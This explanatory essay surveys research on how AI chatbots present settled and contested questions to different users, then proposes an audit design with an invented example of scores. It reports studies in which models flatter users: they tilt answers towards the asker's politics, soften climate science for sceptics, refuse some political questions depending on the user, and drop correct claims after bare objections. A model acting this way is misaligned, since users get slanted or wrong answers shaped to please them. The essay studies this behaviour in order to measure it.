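Researchers test how an AI presents disagreement by asking it the same question many times, changing one thing about the user or the request, and comparing the replies. This can show a developer how its chatbot responds to a user who is angry or has already said how they vote, which the developer can't learn from carefully wording a few answers. The AI's answer should be the same whoever asks, whether the question is about vaccines and autism or the minimum wage. On the minimum wage, the answer should also say that economists disagree.

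### Settled questions and sceptical users

*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* tested whether models retreat from a scientific consensus when a user doubts it. Three small open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, answered questions about climate change, vaccine safety and evolution. The user either asked about an established fact or repeated a common myth, in a tone that was neutral, concerned, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical. The main measure was how often each of the 135,000 replies used phrases that assert the consensus, hedge, or present the matter as open.

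On climate, no model retreated from the consensus when the user was strongly sceptical. Llama's rate of consensus phrases nearly tripled, from 0.066 with a neutral user to 0.185, while Qwen's rose by 0.054 and Mistral's barely changed. A user who was merely concerned had almost no effect, so the models that changed were responding to doubt. When a sceptical user repeated a vaccine myth, however, Llama's rate fell by 0.050, though it had risen by 0.133 for climate myths. Only Llama showed this drop, but testing only climate would have missed it.

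Counting phrases is a crude measure. A model can write "scientists agree" more often without giving a better reason, and Llama's weaker replies about vaccines may still have been accurate. When a separate AI judge compared Llama's replies in pairs, it judged the reply to the sceptic more assertive 63.6 percent of the time, somewhat more often than chance.

Longer conversations gave different results. Over five turns of growing scepticism about climate change, Llama's average firmness hardly moved, but it became less firm about facts and firmer in correcting myths. Mistral's answers, which had seemed unaffected by scepticism, began to change. A classifier trained on the models' activations distinguished sceptical users from neutral ones with 100 percent accuracy for Llama and Qwen, but only 72 percent for Mistral. Mistral may therefore have seemed steady because its activations barely reflected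 the users' doubt. The longer test used few questions, and much larger models may behave differently.

In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 conversations with six newer systems. A scripted user revealed a view over seven turns, asked a question and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Two AI judges scored the replies. On climate change, a score of 10 out of 10 meant that the system said warming is serious and caused by humans.

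GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral averaged more than 9.8 with strong sceptics, and less than 0.2 points higher with people who strongly accepted the evidence. Grok averaged 9.64 with users who had revealed nothing, but 6.78 with strong sceptics. Gemma took a position in only a little over half of its replies to sceptics, but kept to the consensus when it did. All six systems condemned Nazism, even to a user who sympathised with it. They could adapt when little was at stake, since all of them moved towards the user's taste on whether pineapple belongs on pizza.

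A low climate score can reflect a factual error or a judgement about severity, and a better test would score the two separately. Most of Grok's replies to sceptics accepted that humans cause warming but played down how serious it is, which is partly a judgement about how much various harms matter. About a quarter sided outright with the sceptic and made the factual error of calling the warming mostly natural.

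### Whether a model knows how experts divide

To test how an AI presents an open question, researchers need a record of what experts think. One such record is the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which asked 1,785 philosophers about 100 questions. In *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, Shi and Haupt (2026) collected the profiles and answers of 277 philosophers. They gave seven models each philosopher's specialities and training, and asked how that philosopher would answer. One of the models was a retrained version of another.

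The simulated philosophers disagreed less than the real ones. On a scale from 0 (reject) to 1 (accept), the variance in the real philosophers' answers to a question averaged 0.062, while the models' averages ranged from 0.026 for GPT-5.1 to 0.043 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On ten questions, Claude had every simulated philosopher give the same answer. The models also relied on stereotypes. In the survey, specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 percentage points more likely than others to favour an Aristotelian view of practical reason, but in the models' simulations the gap averaged 69 points.

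This doesn't prove that a model would misreport the split if a user asked about it. Suppose 60 percent of philosophers accept a view and nothing in their profiles shows which ones. A model that has learned this figure and gives the likeliest answer for each person will answer "accept" for all 277. Its answers then have zero variance, even though it could have told a user that 60 percent accept the view. Shi and Haupt used a setting that makes models give their likeliest answer, which encourages this uniformity. Their result is a good reason not to replace a survey of experts with a survey of simulated experts.

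Other simulations also understate disagreement. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), simulated respondents kept only about a quarter of the spread in people's real answers to the World Values Survey. They kept far more of it on the topic of homosexuality in Singapore, perhaps because that dispute is well known. An AI also can't reliably tell whether a question is open by having copies of itself discuss it. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, the simulated groups that reached near-total agreement had mostly agreed on a wrong answer.

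*Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models* measured how much the claims in models' answers vary. Newer models' answers varied more than older models' answers, but less than web search results. Variety is a poor target by itself, because a web search also turns up false claims.

A more direct test would be to ask the model what share of experts hold each view and compare its answer with a survey. In the $9 minimum-wage poll, 34 percent of economists expected noticeable harm, so an answer of 70 percent would overstate support for that view by 36 points.

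### Requests to argue each side

Political tests often use paired prompts. A tester asks for an essay in favour of assisted dying, then for one against it, and compares their length, the quality of their arguments and the number of caveats. The tester also notes whether the AI refuses to write either essay. Anthropic tests its models for even-handedness with paired requests, according to Timoneda, while OpenAI uses about 500 prompts in five versions, each with a different political slant. Both companies score single replies, so their tests can't detect a change that builds up over a conversation.

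Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, ran a similar test on a large scale before Sweden's election in September 2026. They combined 107 policy proposals with 77 writing tasks, such as speeches and opinion pieces, and worded each request in a neutral, a positive and a negative form. They gave each of six models the resulting 24,717 prompts, which produced 148,302 texts in all. When a request called the proposal a good idea, the models argued for it 83 to 93 percent of the time on average. When a request called it a bad idea, they argued against it 97 to 99 percent of the time. The models followed negative requests more often than positive ones, but this isn't a left-wing or right-wing bias, because the proposals came from both the left and the right.

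A model can do well on paired prompts and still steer its users. All six models that Pradhan and colleagues tested argued either side on request, but several favoured their own side when a user wanted advice. Testers therefore also need requests that don't name a side.

### Political questions with no side requested

With neutral wording, the models in the Swedish study differed much more. GPT wrote mostly balanced or ambivalent texts on 77 of the 107 proposals. Grok wrote mostly one-sided texts in favour of 50 proposals, and DeepSeek did so for 38. No model wrote mostly opposing texts on any proposal. The wording may partly explain this tilt in favour, since the researchers' example of a neutral request is for an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro".

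Bruinsma and colleagues also compared the texts with the positions of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant. Being closest to a party may also be weak evidence of a model's leanings because of how the study measured distance. It scored each party's position on a proposal as −2, −1, +1 or +2 and a neutral text as 0, so a model that wrote only neutral texts would be between 1 and 2 points from every party. Such a model would be closest to the party with the mildest positions, whatever that party's politics. The models' average distances from the Social Democrats were about 1.5, which is within that range.

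Averages can also hide inconsistency. On whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, Grok wrote 12 texts in favour, 25 neutral ones and 37 against, and refused three times. Its average was −0.46, compared with +0.83 for the other models. Overall, Grok did lean against the proposal, but someone who asked it for a speech might get the opposite position from someone who asked for a letter. The researchers ran each prompt only once, used an AI to classify the texts, and had not finished checking its labels against human ones.

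The Washington Post reached a different conclusion about GPT. The newspaper asked six models more than two dozen political questions developed by researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93 percent, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. For example, GPT-5.5 backed higher taxes on the wealthy, although OpenAI's rules use almost the same question to illustrate when the model should give the case for each side.

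Much of the difference between the two studies could come from their methods. The Post limited answers to 30 words (AInauten, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, 2026), while the Swedish study allowed hundreds. A model that would normally give both sides may give only one when limited to 30 words. But Gemini usually gave both within that limit, so the limit can't be the whole explanation. The studies also used different languages, tasks and versions of the models. Quoting only one study's result would give a misleading picture of GPT.

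### Answers that depend on who is asking

Neither study gave the models any information about the user. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) says that the Swedish team plans to examine the effect of conversation history next. Timoneda's audit shows that information about the user can change a model's answers. On a scale from 0 (abortion should be illegal in all cases) to 10 (it should be legal in all cases), GPT-5.5 averaged 8.40 with strongly liberal users and 4.82 with strongly conservative ones. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position on abortion in 35 percent of its replies to strongly conservative users but only about 3 percent of its replies to everyone else, and Gemma never took one.

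Timoneda counts a reply as a refusal if it describes both sides without giving its own view. On a question about values, such a reply may be the best one available, so a high refusal rate isn't necessarily a fault. It is harder to defend refusing some users and answering others because of their politics. A test that scores every refusal as a neutral 5 would miss this unequal treatment. It would also have missed most of the change between two versions of Grok, which averaged 5.10 and 4.72 with refusals scored that way. When the older version answered strongly liberal users, which it mostly did only after the second request for a direct answer, it averaged 9.2. The newer one averaged below 5.

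Refusing a direct question doesn't undo a system's earlier replies. DeepSeek declined about three-quarters of the direct questions about abortion, but it had already replied to each of the user's statements, and those replies increasingly favoured the user's side.

The scripted users stated their views more plainly than most people do. Princeton researchers recruited 160 real ChatGPT users in five US states just before the midterm elections for *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Center for Information Technology Policy, 2026). A browser extension sent political questions through each person's account, twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. Answers to the same question always differ a little, so the researchers used the two answers without memory to estimate how much difference to expect from chance.

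Answers with memory differed in slant from answers without it by slightly more than chance, about 0.1 points on a seven-point scale. On average, memory moved answers towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations. ChatGPT told people how to vote in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The slant came mainly from what the answers emphasised.

This effect is much smaller than the one Timoneda found, and few people could notice it in a single answer. The audit may underestimate it, because ChatGPT often has access to a user's name and rough location even with memory off. The results are preliminary, and the audit did not measure whether the slant influenced anyone's vote. But its method is the best available for testing the answers people receive, because it uses their own accounts.

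### When users push back

*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* examined how models respond when a user disputes an answer. The researchers asked 14 models 210 questions and disputed the answers using six types of challenge. They used three types on each fact or explanation and five on each piece of advice. Some challenges attacked the claim ("That's completely false"), and others attacked the evidence, the model's competence or its right to give advice. For each of the 32,340 replies, an AI judge recorded whether the model kept its claim, whose authority it appealed to, how it treated the user, and what support it offered.

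The models validated the user in 85 percent of replies, for example by apologising or praising the objection, but kept their original claim in 65 percent. Even when they apologised, they kept the claim 59 percent of the time, so counting apologies as concessions would greatly overestimate how often models give in. GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in 0.8 percent of replies and a small DeepSeek model in 40 percent. Models referred users to an outside authority, such as a doctor, in 57 percent of replies about health advice, but in 6 percent of replies to factual questions on any subject.

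These figures don't show which models behaved well. A model should keep a claim only if it is true, and the researchers deliberately did not judge whether the claims were true. Their challenges also express disagreement without offering new evidence. On the minimum wage, for example, a bare "That's baseless" should not change the AI's estimate, but the objection about dividing jobs by population should make it reconsider. A test needs both kinds of challenge to identify sycophantic models, which give in to both, and dogmatic ones, which resist both.

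### A combined test for one system

A developer or an outside auditor could combine these methods in one test of about 2,000 replies. They would start with ten settled questions, ten open on the evidence and ten open on values. For each question open on the evidence, they would need a recent survey of experts. They should publish their classification of the questions before running the test, so that they can't adjust it to suit the results.

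Three scripted users, one neutral and two who lean in opposite directions, each ask every question ten times, starting a new conversation each time, for a total of 900 conversations. The user then disputes the reply, half the time without a reason and half the time with an argument. The argument is a good one that the reply left out if the question is open, and a familiar bad one if the question is settled. The auditor also asks five times for an essay on each side of each of the 20 open questions, which adds 200 replies.

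The auditor then takes five measurements:

1. **Settled questions:** how often the first reply clearly gives the accepted answer, for each type of user.
2. **Questions open on the evidence:** what share of experts readers think hold the leading view after they have read a reply to the neutral user, compared with the survey.
3. **Questions open on values:** how far replies lean towards one side, from −2 to +2, for users on each side.
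4. **Essays on request:** how often the system argues the side it was given.
5. **Challenges:** how often the system changes its answer after a challenge without a reason, and after a good argument.

For the second measurement, the auditor should ask people who know little about the subject, because a reply can state the right percentage and still leave the wrong impression. AI judges from at least two companies can score the other measurements, with people checking a sample. For questions about values, the auditor could also collect ratings from both political sides and count the views each reply covers.

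Ten runs are enough to reveal large inconsistencies on a single question. For an overall result, adding questions helps more than adding runs, because replies to the same question tend to be similar. The auditor should test the product people use, repeat part of the test with web search and memory turned on, and rerun the test whenever the developer releases a new version.

| Problem | What the results look like |
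|---|---|
| False balance | Replies to settled questions are often unclear whoever asks, and readers think experts are more evenly divided than they are |
| False consensus | Readers overestimate support for the leading view, or replies about values favour the same side whoever asks |
| Sycophancy | Replies move towards the user's side, or change after a challenge that gives no reason |

### An invented set of scores

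Suppose an auditor tests system A and gets the results below. System B is included for comparison. In the surveys, the leading view has 60 percent support on average.

| Measurement | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Settled: clear answer for a neutral user | 98% | 50% |
| Settled: clear answer for a user who doubts it | 71% | 50% |
| Settled: clear answer for a user who accepts it | 99% | 50% |
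| Evidence: readers' estimate of support for the leading view | 82% | 52% |
| Values: lean with users on the positive side | +0.9 | 0.0 |
| Values: lean with users on the negative side | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| Essays that argue the requested side | 100% | 100% |
| Answer changed after a challenge without a reason | 30% | 10% |
| Answer changed after a good argument | 35% | 70% |

System A looks excellent on settled questions if it is tested only with a neutral user. It gives a clear answer much less often to users who doubt the settled view, and they need one most. On questions of value, it leans towards the user's side. Both results are signs of sycophancy. Its response to challenges is another, since a good argument changes its answer hardly more often than a bare objection does. On questions the evidence hasn't settled, it has a different problem, false consensus, which leads readers to overestimate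 support for the leading view by 22 points.

System B treats all users alike and responds to reasons, but it creates false balance. It gives a clear answer to only half of the settled questions and leaves readers thinking that experts are more evenly divided than they are.

Suppose the auditor wants one score out of 100 for each system. Averaging the three results on settled questions gives A 89 and B 50. Subtracting the error in readers' estimates from 100 gives A 78 and B 92. Scoring neutrality on values by how close the average lean is to zero gives A 95 and B 100. Both systems get 100 for the essays. For keeping their answers when a challenge gives no reason, A gets 70 and B gets 90. The average of these five scores is 86 for both systems.

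The overall score doesn't show what is wrong with each system. A gets 95 for neutrality because its leans in opposite directions nearly cancel out, though almost no user with a view gets a neutral answer. Changing the weights doesn't solve the problem. If settled questions count for half the score, A wins by 88 to 73. If resisting empty challenges counts for half, B wins by 88 to 80. Choosing between these weights requires judging whether misleading people about settled science is worse than giving in to their empty challenges, which no one can determine from the test results.

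People can also dispute how the questions are classified. An economist who thinks the evidence of job losses is conclusive would count a confident answer on the minimum wage as correct, while the auditor would count it as false consensus. A score can also stop measuring what it was meant to when developers train for it. For example, a developer could get a perfect score for resisting empty challenges by training a model never to change its answer, which would also make it ignore good arguments.

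Results are more useful when they are published separately for each question and type of user, along with the replies. A critic who would classify the minimum wage question differently can then recalculate the results, and a parent who doubts vaccines can look up what the system tells people like them.
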